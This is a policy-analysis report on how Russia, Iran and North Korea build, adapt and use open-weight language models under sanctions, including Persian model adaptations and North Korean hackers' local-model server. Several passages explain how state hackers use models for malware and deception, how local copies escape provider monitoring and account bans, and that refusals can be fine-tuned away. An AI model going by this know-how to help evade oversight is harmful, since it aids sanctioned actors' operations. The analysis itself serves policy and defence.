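Download counts can be misleading. For example, a developer called ENOSYS posted a modified copy of the small GigaChat 3.1 in April 2026. PromptLayer's *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B-750-v1-GGUF* lists 49,000 downloads for it but only two likes, while Sber's own 10-billion-parameter GigaChat 3 had 60 likes and about 4,000 monthly downloads. Automated requests probably account for most downloads of the ENOSYS copy.

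Other derivatives are clearly the work of interested people, at no cost to Sber. The four-bit *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4* leaves the routers and shared experts uncompressed, because small errors there would ruin the answers in ways that are hard to notice.

Sber's newer designs may have put some users off. GigaChat 3 ran on standard software, but according to its model card, GigaChat 3.5 needs unfinished versions of two common serving programs, with changes that the programs' maintainers had not yet accepted. A foreign developer who doesn't particularly need Russian has little reason to take that trouble, or accept the legal risk of using a sanctioned bank's model, when stronger Chinese models are free.

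## Iran: Persian models, a national platform and the 2026 war

Iran has published nothing on the scale of GigaChat. The best-known Persian models have at most 13 billion parameters, and their developers started from American or French weights. In March 2025 the government presented a national AI platform designed to work without any foreign service. In April 2026 a US-Israeli airstrike hit the university computing centre that supported the platform.

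### A top-ten ambition

In November 2021 Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, urged Iran to become one of the world's ten leading countries in AI. The roadmap that followed set 2032 as the target. It called for $8 billion of investment and 600,000 trained specialists, according to *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), an analysis by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. Actual budgets have been far smaller. Reports of the initial state allocation range from $50 million to $83 million, and in January 2025 a state development fund agreed to add $15.6 million in funding and $100 million in loans. By comparison, Recorded Future puts the AI budget of the United Arab Emirates at about $1.2 billion.

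Khamenei gave another reason for urgency in August 2024, when he warned that a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might one day regulate AI. He told the government to master the technology's deeper layers.

Several institutions share control of the programme. The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which answers only to the Supreme Leader, approves national AI policy. The vice presidency for science, under Hossein Afshin, runs the main projects. A National AI Organisation opened in July 2024 to carry out the strategy, but by March 2025 the semi-official news agency Tasnim was suggesting that the government might dissolve it.

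Parliament has since given the organisation a firmer legal basis. On 13 September 2026 the speaker sent President Masoud Pezeshkian a 12-article law on AI development, as the Iranian state channel Al-Alam (2026) reported in *إيران تقر قانونا وطنيا لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The law makes the organisation independent, under the president's supervision. It requires the organisation to use existing staff, facilities and funds, so it probably brings little new money.

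### What "open-source" means for the national platform

Work on the platform began in October 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations*. Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering university, developed it with the vice presidency. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) lists its parts as GPUs, language and multimodal models, software agents, and applications for particular industries. The platform is therefore closer to a domestic cloud service than to a single model like GigaChat.

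Afshin presented the prototype on 15 March 2025. He promised access for specialists within six months, a public test version in September 2025 and the final version in March 2026.

Officials call the platform open-source, which could mean that its developers built it from free software, that they will publish its code, or that they will publish its models' weights. The officials' statements clearly support only the first meaning. Sharif's representative, Hossein Asadi, said that the developers had used an open-source framework. CISTC's official announcement, *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, presents a large open Persian language model as a separate plan, which suggests that the prototype did not yet have a large Iranian model of its own.

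The claim that the platform uses no foreign interface also does not rule out a foreign model. An application programming interface (API) lets a program send requests to someone else's server. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads a research institute involved in the project, said, "We are not taking any API from any foreign platform." He added that the platform would keep working on Iran's national network if the country lost its connection to the outside world. A copy of Qwen or Llama on a server in Tehran would meet both conditions. Officials have not named the models inside the platform, so it could be on almost any rung of the ladder of dependence, including the lowest.

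### Persian models and their starting weights

Developers outside the state platform have been more open about which models they built on. *TARAZ* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Persian culture, includes six models adapted to Persian, all derived from foreign models. The table lists the main Persian models with downloadable weights.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Starting model | Licence of the starting model |
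|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maral | MaralGPT | 2023 | 7 billion | Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| PersianLLaMA | Abbasi and colleagues | 2023 | 13 billion | Llama 2 | Llama 2 licence |
| PersianMind | Rostami and colleagues | 2024 | 7 billion | Llama 2 | Llama 2 licence |
| Dorna | Part AI | 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3 | Llama 3 licence |
| Dorna2 | Part AI | By 2025 | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 licence |
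| Matina | Hosseinbeigi and colleagues | 2025 | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 licence |
| Persian-Phi | Shahid Beheshti University | 2025 | 3.85 billion | Phi-3 Mini | MIT |

MaralGPT fine-tuned Mistral on a machine translation of an English instruction set. The PersianMind team added 10,000 Persian tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary and trained it on 2 billion tokens of Persian. Matina consists of five versions of Llama, fine-tuned for subjects such as cooking and tourism, and a classifier that chooses between them.

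Licences have had little practical effect. Part AI, for example, called its model Dorna-Llama3-8B-Instruct, despite Meta's rule that "Llama 3" must come first.

Part AI also helped to build the main tests of such models. It launched a public leaderboard with Amirkabir University in 2024, and its staff worked on a larger test described in *MELAC* (Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues, 2025). The team compared 41 models on 19 sets of questions, which covered topics such as Iranian law, proverbs and verb grammar and included about 50,000 questions from entrance and professional exams. They kept the test sets private so that developers could not train on them. OpenAI's models did best. Part AI had good reason to prefer a different result, so this is good evidence that Persian fine-tuning had not made up for a weaker starting model.

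### From Phi-3 to Persian-Phi

Persian-Phi is the best-documented recent example of an Iranian team adapting a foreign model, in this case Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, which was trained mainly on English. Akhlaghi, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025), of Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, explain in *Persian-Phi* that they chose it partly because they had limited computing power.

The original tokeniser split Persian almost into single letters, so the team first trained a new one on Persian Wikipedia and added 4,921 of its tokens to the existing vocabulary. This reduced the sentence "Ali went to school with his friends" from 30 tokens to 14.

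The new tokens started with random vectors that the model could not yet use, so the team began with a warm-up on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. They translated the stories into Persian with Google Translate and alternated English and Persian paragraphs, so that the model could connect each new Persian token to English words it had already learned. This stage used about 500 million tokens.

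During the warm-up the team trained the new vectors in full but barely changed the rest of the network. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix *W* fixed and learns a small correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The developer trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k*. For a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix and *r* = 4, that means about 25,000 numbers instead of 9.4 million. Across the whole network, the corrections came to about 6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the total. LoRA saves a lot of memory because the training program stores gradients and running averages only for the numbers it changes. It also limits how much of its English ability the model can lose.

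After the warm-up, the model reached a perplexity of 2.45 on held-out bilingual stories, which is equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 41%. The result shows that the new tokens worked, but it is a weak measure of Persian ability because the stories used a small child's vocabulary and half the paragraphs were translations of text the model had just read.

The team then continued pretraining with a higher *r*, so that the model could change more. It used Wikipedia and a Persian web corpus of 41 billion tokens, and removed duplicates and poor-quality text. Many news sites in the corpus carried near-identical stories, so the team kept only one agency, YJC, which belongs to the state broadcaster. The model therefore learned about recent Iranian news largely from a government outlet. Finally, the team fine-tuned the model on instructions in Persian and English.

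Akhlaghi and colleagues report that the finished model is competitive with multilingual models of similar size on the Open Persian LLM Leaderboard. Among other adapted models, they cite PersianMind, which scored close to GPT-3.5 on reading comprehension, and Dorna, which scored better in Persian than the Llama 3 model it came from. These are useful gains for small models, but GPT-3.5 was already old when PersianMind appeared.

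The work needed little hardware. Training on the entire 41-billion-token corpus would take at most about 9 × 10²⁰ operations by the 6 × *N* × *D* rule. A single server with eight A100 processors, running at 40% of peak speed, could do that in about 11 days. Microsoft's pretraining of Phi-3 Mini took about 80 times as much computation.

### No large model from scratch

No sizeable Iranian language model trained from scratch is widely known. The much smaller ParsBERT, a Persian model from 2020 with about 160 million parameters, was trained this way, but it analyses text and cannot hold a conversation. Recorded Future found no company in Iran building foundation models in April 2025, although the Indian data provider Tracxn had counted at least 85 Iranian firms advertising AI products. Several Iranian companies offer chatbots, some in Persian, but Recorded Future could not determine whether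 any had its own model.

The strongest hint of something larger comes from Sharif. Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning* reports that the university's president, Masoud Tajrishi, said after the strike that it had spent two years training AI models in Persian. His description fits training from scratch and continued pretraining of Llama or Qwen equally well, and Sharif has not published weights that would let outsiders check.

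Data would be an obstacle even with enough processors. A common guideline from Google DeepMind's 2022 research is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the 41-billion-token corpus would support a model of only about 2 billion parameters. An Iranian developer could add English text, as Sber did, but training would then require more computation. On 100 A100s running at 40% of peak speed, repeating Yandex's training of its 8-billion-parameter model would take about 21 months.

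Researchers abroad have also worked on Persian models, which makes it harder to label a model by country. *Extending LLMs to New Languages* (2024), for example, a collaboration between the University of Tehran and Monash University in Australia, adapted Llama to Persian. Its training data included YJC and Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster. Such work gives developers in Tehran more to download and copy, but it is poor evidence of what Iranian laboratories could do alone.

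### Processors, blocked services and emigration

Iranian officials say they built a GPU farm for the national platform, but they have not published the number or type of its processors. Data Center Dynamics' *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system* notes that sanctions leave it unclear which ones Iran could have bought. The older Simorgh supercomputer, which Amirkabir University presented in 2021, gives some sense of scale. It ran at 1 petaflops, or a thousand trillion operations a second, and cost about $4.5 million. HPCwire's *Iran Launches Simorgh Supercomputer* (2021) reports that at least some of its hardware came from abroad. Yandex's fastest machine that year was more than 20 times as fast.

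Domestic manufacturing will not close the gap soon. In December 2024 Afshin announced a project to produce very pure silicon wafers, the raw material for chips. Printing an advanced processor on a wafer is far harder than making the wafer, and Iran has no factory that can do it. Iran imports AI hardware mainly through the UAE, but also from China, Turkey and India, according to a European report cited by Iran International.

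Between October 2024 and August 2025, IranDoc, a state information institute in Tehran, built a server from six Nvidia RTX 3090s, gaming cards that first went on sale in 2020. Jalalimanesh (2025), in a project summary for the institute, describes a custom metal frame and liquid cooling to fit all six cards into one machine. The server ran DeepSeek-70B and the 90-billion-parameter vision version of Llama. The cards have 144 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for either model at eight bits per parameter but not at sixteen. Running a foreign model unchanged is the most basic way to use an open-weight model, but it gives the institute a capable assistant that no foreign company can switch off.

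Sharif faces additional restrictions because the European Union, Britain and Japan have sanctioned it for work on military and missile projects. Iranian AI researchers have had outside help, although Tajrishi said that no country had been willing to share AI knowledge with Iran and that its researchers had done everything themselves. An Iranian study of papers from 1978 to 2022 found that Americans were the most frequent foreign co-authors on Iranian AI research, and the national platform relies on open-source software.

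Iranian researchers have more trouble getting access to foreign services than to foreign papers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in Iran. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, also blocked Iranian users from 2019 until 2021, when it obtained a special US licence. Despite these restrictions, the MELAC team used an OpenAI model to adapt English test questions to Iranian culture, and the Persian-Phi team used Google's translation service.

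Iran also loses many of the people who could build its models. In a 2021 survey by the Iran Migration Observatory, half of start-up workers and 44% of graduates planned to emigrate. They blamed censorship, unpredictable internet rules and low pay.

The government's internet shutdowns make the work even harder. After the war began on 28 February 2026, connectivity fell to about 2% of its earlier level, according to Iran Daily's *US-Israeli war inflicts '$335m direct damage' on IT sector*. The authorities partly restored access in May, and in June an official announced that Iran would no longer use blackouts, according to Washington Examiner's *Iranian communications official says internet blackouts are over* (2026). During a blackout, which the platform's designers had planned for, a developer cannot download new weights or software libraries, but models already on local machines keep working.

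### The strike on Sharif

In the early hours of 6 April 2026, two days before a ceasefire, an airstrike hit Sharif's Information and Communication Technology Center. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) said the strike had destroyed servers, digital infrastructure and decades of research data. According to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), state media said the data centre supported the national AI platform. A student who worked there told Middle East Eye that most of the equipment was gone.

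The purpose of the strike is disputed. Israel had said it would attack military infrastructure inside Iranian academic institutions, and Sharif has done military research, but the student said this centre had no military connection. Tajrishi believed the attackers wanted to keep Iran from developing AI. Neither government gave an official reason for hitting the university.

The attacks affected more than 30 universities, including Sharif, according to the science minister. A strike hit a photonics laboratory at Shahid Beheshti, the home of Persian-Phi. Iran Daily gives a headline figure of $335 million for direct damage to the IT sector. In July, Afshin put the damage to research infrastructure at $300 million, according to Libnanews' *Official* (2026). Both figures come from the Iranian side, and it is unclear how far they overlap.

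The final version of the platform was due in March, during the war, and no public release has been widely reported. How much the developers lost depends partly on their backups. A 70-billion-parameter model at sixteen bits takes up about 140 gigabytes, small enough to back up on a portable drive, and they could download any foreign weights again. Training data and locally trained weights would be lost unless someone had kept a copy elsewhere. Processors are the hardest to replace, because Iran would have to smuggle them in.

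Iran has continued the programme since then. Afshin promised in July to rebuild, and at the end of the month Iran became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, as Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. Membership could bring training and shared research, but it does not oblige China to supply chips. Sharif has opened a centre that uses AI to save energy in industry, according to Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026). On 2 December, Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026) reported that the president had called for practical uses of AI. These aims are more modest than a top-ten place, and existing open-weight models could serve most of them.

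### Faster operations of a familiar kind

The Iranian state's hackers and propagandists used AI without waiting for a national platform. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (July 2026) concluded that AI had very likely sped up Iran's existing cyberattacks, propaganda and domestic repression, without creating new capabilities.

Groups linked to Iran used language models in cyberattacks to research targets, write and correct code, translate, and draft deceptive messages. The basic methods predated these tools. The security company HarfangLab found signs of AI throughout the malware used in one campaign against Iranian activists, but also found that AI had not made up for the malware developers' shallow technical understanding.

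Recorded Future saw the clearest effect in propaganda. One group that made animated videos mocking American and Israeli leaders said that AI let it produce a two-minute film in about a day. The group calls itself independent, though its representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. Iranian diplomatic accounts, which posted many AI-generated images and clips, drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, though view counts are poor evidence that anyone changed their mind.

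There is much less evidence of military use. Before the war, Iranian commanders advertised AI in drones, missiles and boats, but no publicly reported examination of wreckage from the fighting has confirmed it. Iran achieved its main military effects by firing large salvos and disrupting shipping, neither of which depends on AI. Its domestic surveillance has used Russian facial-recognition software since 2019, along with Chinese cameras. These systems are a separate technology from language models, and a limit on publishing weights would not affect them.

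### Hosted or downloaded

When Recorded Future can identify the language model that Iranian hackers used, it is usually ChatGPT or Gemini. Both run on servers in the United States, whose sanctions cover almost all dealings with Iran. The hackers have practical reasons to choose hosted models, which are usually stronger than models they could run themselves, need no processors in Iran, and cost little or nothing. If a company closes an account, they can open another under a false name.

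However, the evidence is biased towards hosted models. OpenAI and Google can examine conversations on their own systems, and both publish reports on the misuse they find. Nobody can do the same for a copy of Qwen running on a private machine. Investigators sometimes find traces of AI in malicious code, such as emojis in error messages, but these rarely identify the model. Iranian groups could be using downloaded models heavily without appearing in any company's report.

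Downloaded models arguably suit a sanctioned state better than hosted ones. No provider can monitor what the state's officials ask, hand their conversations to an American investigator or cut them off in a crisis. Sensitive documents stay inside the country, and a developer can fine-tune away a model's refusals. IranDoc's server shows that even a modest institute can manage this, although nothing suggests it used the server for anything harmful.

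That privacy requires the state to supply its own hardware and accept lower quality, so it will probably use hosted models for routine work and local ones for secrets. The balance could shift toward local models even if no new chips reach Tehran, because the same six gaming cards will run a stronger model as soon as someone abroad publishes one of similar size.

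## North Korea: AI use without public models

North Korea is not known to have published the weights of any language model. State television showed a chatbot in November 2026, but its developers have not described the model behind it. North Korean hackers and IT workers widely use foreign models. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that one hacking group had also set up software to run open-weight models on a server it controlled.

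### Fountain of Wisdom

The chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, appeared on the educational channel Ryongnamsan TV on 17 November. It takes questions in Korean and English and can translate (임, *북한, AI 챗봇 ‘지혜의 샘’ 공개…“사회·정치 질문 말라”*, 2026). Researchers at Kim Il Sung University, the country's most prestigious, and a Pyongyang software company developed it, according to The News International's *North Korea unveils ‘Fountain of Wisdom’ AI chatbot with strict limits* (2026). 38 North, a research programme at the Stimson Center in Washington, says it appears to be North Korea's first AI chatbot, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026).

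A notice under the North Korean chatbot's chat window restricts users to science and technology. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes a translation in *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot, and We Are Terrified*: "Do not ask questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions." She suggests that the state fears the chatbot might contradict the official line. That fear would make most sense if the model was trained partly on foreign text, though cautious officials might have added the notice anyway.

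*North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (Morales, 2026) quotes North Korea's description of the system as an "our style generative AI model". "Our style" is a stock phrase in North Korean politics, as in "socialism of our style", and does not rule out foreign starting weights. The developers could have trained a small model from scratch, adapted an existing one such as Qwen, or put a new interface on an unchanged download. Adapting a foreign model would have been by far the easiest way to get a useful bilingual chatbot, but there is no direct evidence that they did so.

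The university had been studying foreign models. In February 2025 a state video showed its researchers using a program titled "GPT-4 Real Case: Writing", according to Asia News Network's *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (2025). One of them, Han Chol-jin, spoke of learning advanced technology and "ways to make it our own". The Korea Times (2025) cautioned that it was unclear whether they could access ChatGPT itself. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI* reports that in June 2025 the university's AI institute announced that it aimed to use "GPT technology" to replace even intellectual labour.

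### What outsiders can check

Nobody abroad can test Fountain of Wisdom, and much of what state media report about North Korean AI is equally hard to verify. In October 2026, state media announced a test of an AI-guided torpedo but released no pictures (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*). In 2021, a propaganda website praised Ryongma, a translation service for seven languages, as "almost at experts' level" in three of them (The Korea Times, 2021, *North Korea develops translator using AI technology*). Such announcements can show which institutions work on AI and what the leadership wants from it, but they are poor evidence of how well the systems perform.

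Journal articles are better evidence of skill because researchers have to explain their methods. But the researchers choose what to publish, and military laboratories have strong reasons to publish little. Security companies recover files from the few hackers' machines they can reach, and they have to infer who used them. AI companies can read what suspected North Koreans ask their models, but only on their own services.

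Governments may know more, but they usually publish conclusions without the evidence. For example, NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* quotes an official of South Korea's National Intelligence Service on "efforts to develop their own generative AI", but the official gave no details of the models or the laboratories. The UN panel that investigated sanctions violations closed in 2024, so one fewer body can now check such statements.

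### Three decades of small models

In January 2024, 38 North published *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a survey of North Korean journals and state media. It traces the country's AI work to the 1990s, when researchers were applying neural networks to practical problems, and to Eunbyul, a 1998 program that played the board game Go. The government set up an AI research institute in 2013, and many universities have added AI courses since 2018. A Pyongyang company has sold phones that it says recognise faces, voices and text.

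The survey examines two projects in detail. In one, nuclear scientists used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far, to arrange fuel in a simulated reactor. In the other, from 2022, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program to fight simulated battles. They rewarded it for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. 38 North infers that the researchers had small artillery battles in mind. Neither project used a language model, and both could run on modest computers.

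38 North also found a 2023 paper on transfer learning, which means adapting a trained model to a new task. The site warns that North Korea could adapt a foreign civilian model for military use, for instance by retraining an object detector on pictures of military equipment. The paper's author and the battle simulation's lead author are both named Ri Jong Hyok, but 38 North does not establish that they are the same person. The warning applies either way, because anyone with a downloaded model and suitable data could do the same.

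### Co-authors abroad

For its second study, *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (August 2024), 38 North searched a database of peer-reviewed papers from 2017 to 2023 using about 800 technical terms from North Korean AI standards and the index of an AI textbook. It found 161 papers with North Korean authors, compared with about 860,000 for China. North Korea ranked 145th out of 160 countries.

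| Co-authors' country | Joint papers, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|
| China | About 70 |
| United States | 1 on AI |
| South Korea | 1 on AI |
| Japan, Germany, Lithuania, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, Egypt, Uganda, Canada | No separate counts given |

Many of the joint papers with countries other than China had little or nothing to do with AI. The search terms included general statistical methods, so the total of 161 probably includes papers that few people would call AI research. But the database leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, where much of the relevant work appears.

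The American paper, from 2017, was about controlling electric motors with a neural network. Its other authors were at Chinese and North Korean universities. The same four people had published a similar paper with Chinese funding in 2016, so they may have finished the work before the UN restricted scientific cooperation that November. The South Korean paper was about recognising printed Chinese characters, and was written by a scholar at George Mason University's campus in Incheon and two colleagues in Pyongyang.

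China is the main partner, and several of the Chinese universities are near the border. However, most of these papers predate ChatGPT, and a joint paper on motors is not evidence that anyone shared the skills needed to train a large language model. North Korean researchers can learn more about those skills from DeepSeek's published reports than from most co-authors.

### A gaming card and what it could run

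The best-known report on North Korean AI chips comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy, a think tank under South Korea's intelligence service. According to Particle.news' *South Korean Report*, the institute reported in November 2025 that researchers in Pyongyang had used banned Nvidia "GeForce RTX 2700" cards in work on recognising faces, tracking several moving objects, imitating voices and identifying accents. Nvidia never sold a card with that number, so the institute probably meant the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018 with 8 gigabytes of memory. According to CryptoRank, the researchers had not used high-end models.

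Bringing such a card into North Korea breaks sanctions, but anyone could buy one from shops in other countries. Having one is therefore weak evidence of access to the processors used in AI data centres. It also doesn't show what the army or the hacking units have, since they do not list their equipment in journals.

Memory is the first limit on what a graphics card can do with a language model, such as one with 32 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model that T-Bank adapted.

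| Task | Memory for the model and training data structures |
|---|---|
| Run it at sixteen bits per parameter | 64 GB |
| Run it at four bits | 16 GB |
| Fine-tune it with LoRA on four-bit weights | About 20 GB |
| Fine-tune every parameter | About 512 GB |

Running the model also requires memory for a cache of earlier tokens, about 2 gigabytes per 8,000 tokens for Qwen3-32B. The four-bit version therefore fits on one 24-gigabyte gaming card, like the six in IranDoc's server in Tehran. It would just fit across three RTX 2070s, and a single RTX 2070 could comfortably run an 8-billion-parameter model.

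Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory because training typically stores 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. LoRA avoids most of this memory use by training only a small correction to the weights. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington used it to fine-tune a 33-billion-parameter model on a single 24-gigabyte card in less than a day.

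Alibaba's pretraining of the same model took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a thousand RTX 2070s more than 18 years at 40% of their peak speed. A laboratory with a few smuggled gaming cards can use and modify a good open model but cannot train one from scratch.

### Renting what it cannot import

North Korea could also rent processors abroad. 38 North's January 2024 survey warned that cloud services offer A100s and H100s to customers over the internet, which bypasses controls on shipping them. No public evidence shows that North Korea has rented them to train a language model, but it could afford to. Eight rented H100s could repeat T-Bank's 40-billion-token stage of further training in about a month, for roughly $11,000 at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on Alibaba's scale would cost about $10 million. North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in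 cryptocurrency in 2025, according to *THE OFFLINE TURN*, an August 2026 analysis by the pseudonymous cyberwarrior76.

North Korea would find it harder to hide its identity when ordering processors for a large training run than for fine-tuning. Start-ups ordinarily place orders for eight processors, and North Korean IT workers already pass themselves off as foreign programmers. An order for 2,000 processors for more than three months would normally involve a negotiated contract, and the provider would have good reason to check who was paying. Better customer checks, which 38 North recommends, would therefore do more to prevent large training runs than to prevent fine-tuning.

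### Workers, thieves and soldiers

38 North's third study, *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (February 2026), describes the state's use of AI rather than its AI research. The clearest examples are economic. IT workers who take remote jobs under false names use language models to write their applications and answer interview questions. In one case, an investigator watched a worker get through an interview this way, and about 20 other companies offering AI work showed interest the same day. From the third quarter of 2025, workers also used faked faces and voices more often.

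North Korean hackers use models to write deceptive messages and to write and fix malicious code. There is less evidence of military use, though 38 North mentions experiments with autonomous systems and attack drones, some still at an early stage. It also reports that some IT workers seek jobs at AI companies, where they could steal proprietary technology for use in North Korea. Such theft could provide access to unpublished models, but the study documents no case of a stolen model in use there.

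The study cites only an investigator's unpublished notes from March 2025. The notes can support the interview story, but not the changes that 38 North dates to later that year. But AI companies have reported similar behaviour, so the general account of IT workers is credible.

These workers may gain more from AI than elite hackers do. cyberwarrior76 cites a security company's finding that people who could not write code without AI stole about $12 million in three months. By contrast, Google's analysts had seen no breakthrough by state hackers as of February 2026. North Korea has also set up an AI unit, Research Center 227, within military intelligence. The unit reportedly has about 90 specialists, but no public evidence connects it to a particular operation.

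### Kimsuky's own server

Kimsuky, a group that works for North Korean military intelligence, had used AI in its attacks before. Genians found AI-generated images in the group's July 2025 attempt to deceive a South Korean military-related organisation, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025). The new finding came from months of logs from a server that the group used to control attacks and develop its tools.

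Genians found three programs on that server for running language models locally: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Ollama creates a pair of key files when it first starts, and both were there, so someone had launched the program. GPT4All had a database for its document-search feature, which finds passages in the user's files that are relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Genians also found components for building AI agents and for using Nvidia processors.

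Genians does not name any language model that Kimsuky ran. It mentions Meta's Llama, Mistral, Google's Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, but only as examples of what Ollama supports. GPT4All's folder contained a list of models, but Genians does not say which models were on it. The only model it identifies in the group's files is Whisper, OpenAI's downloadable speech-recognition model. The files also included a Korean guide to using Whisper.

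The files are good evidence that the group installed local-model software and tried at least some of it, but much weaker evidence of how often it used the software or how well it worked. A document-search database could contain stolen files or just a few test pages. cyberwarrior76 concludes that Kimsuky now routinely sorts stolen data with this software, partly because the logs contain a request to look for exposed passwords and wallet details. But Genians could not confirm that anyone had submitted that request to an AI service, local or hosted.

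Genians judges that the group was still learning. The server held beginners' guides in Korean, and Genians found no training datasets or fine-tuned models. The case for a North Korean operator is fairly strong, because the typed Korean repeatedly used northern spellings, even after corrections. However, the account comes only from Genians, which sells security software, and cyberwarrior76 notes that news agencies could not verify it independently.

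### Closing an account and recalling a file

The same logs show the operator translating questions into English with Google Translate and pasting them into ChatGPT. The provider can refuse such a request, keep a record of it, link the account to others and close them all. OpenAI removed accounts linked to North Korean groups in February 2025, and by March 2026 Microsoft had reported disrupting thousands of accounts connected to IT workers. People practised in using false identities can open new accounts, but they lose time, and the provider learns what they were trying to do.

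A local model gives the provider none of these chances. Ollama reads the weights from the machine's disk and needs no internet connection once the file is there. If the file were a Qwen model, Alibaba could publish a safer version, but Kimsuky's copy would stay the same. To stop Kimsuky from using the model, somebody would have to find every copy it has and seize or damage the machines that hold them.

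Kimsuky nevertheless kept using ChatGPT and Cursor, a hosted coding assistant, probably because they are much stronger than anything an ordinary server can run. Other North Korean groups also still use hosted tools. In November 2026 Google reported that suspected North Korean hackers had abused AI coding assistants in attacks on cryptocurrency organisations, according to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026).

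If North Korean hackers move their most sensitive work to local models, AI companies could close fewer North Korean accounts even though the hackers use AI as much as before. Investigators would then have to find the evidence on the hackers' own machines, as Genians did.

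## What these states would keep if China and America stopped publishing weights

Any open-weight models on Kimsuky's server would keep working even if their publishers stopped releasing new ones. So would the far larger number of copies in Russia, where companies run Chinese models on their own machines or rent them from Russian cloud providers. According to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), Yandex's own models handled 54% of the tokens on Yandex AI Studio, the company's platform for business customers, in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen handled 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5%, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5%.

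The head of the Yandex platform said that use of Chinese models had grown more than fivefold since the previous year. On MWS Cloud, owned by the telecoms company MTS, their use over six months was 11 times the total for all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose about 22-fold. Qwen came first there, followed by Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. Cloud.ru, which belonged to Sber's group until 2022, reported that its total token use had grown 18-fold in less than eight months. It gave no exact share for Chinese models, but said they accounted for "a significant portion" of demand.

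Price and quality explain much of this growth. Chinese models are also easier to pay for, since many Western companies no longer operate in Russia. *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (The Moscow Times, 2026) adds that customers can run the Chinese models on domestic infrastructure.

### What token shares measure

A token count measures how much text a model reads and writes. It includes standing instructions, background documents and repeated requests, as Vladislav Kudinov of the software company Veai points out in ComNews' *Российские компании массово перешли на китайские LLM* (2026). A coding agent that rereads the same files at every step can use more tokens than a department asking short questions.

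By T-Bank's measurements, Qwen needs about 1.3 times as many tokens for a Russian text as a model whose tokeniser has a vocabulary suited to Russian. If that ratio held for all the foreign models on Yandex's platform, Yandex's own models handled about 60% of the text there, although they accounted for 54% of the tokens.

The growth figures also start from a very low base. MWS counted just over 400 billion tokens processed by Chinese models in half a year, while DeepSeek reported handling 776 billion on its own service in one day in February 2025.

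None of these figures covers companies that download a model and run it privately. Austin Horng-En Wang and Kyle Siler-Evans of the RAND Corporation acknowledge the same gap in their comparison of visits to AI companies' websites in 135 countries, according to Conversable Economist's *US China competition for AI markets* (2026). Consumers also behave differently from businesses. In the first quarter of 2026, 67% of Russian AI users used Yandex's Alice AI, 29% used DeepSeek and 7% used ChatGPT, according to a study by the mobile operator Beeline's analytics service, reported in www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). The shares total more than 100%, presumably because some people use several services.

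In May 2026, Yandex Cloud's catalogue, *Common instance models*, listed Alice AI LLM and several versions of YandexGPT. At least two of these "Yandex's own models", Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT 5 Pro, began from foreign weights. Models labelled as foreign handled 42% of the platform's tokens, but the share that passed through weights first trained abroad was probably much higher. Customers may have chosen foreign models partly because some accepted longer inputs. Yandex's text models accepted about 32,000 tokens at a time, while the largest Qwen accepted 262,000.

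### Weights already downloaded

If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Russian companies would lose access only to later versions. Vladimir Fadeev, who heads an AI laboratory at the Russian software company Pervy Bit, made this point to ComNews about possible Chinese limits.

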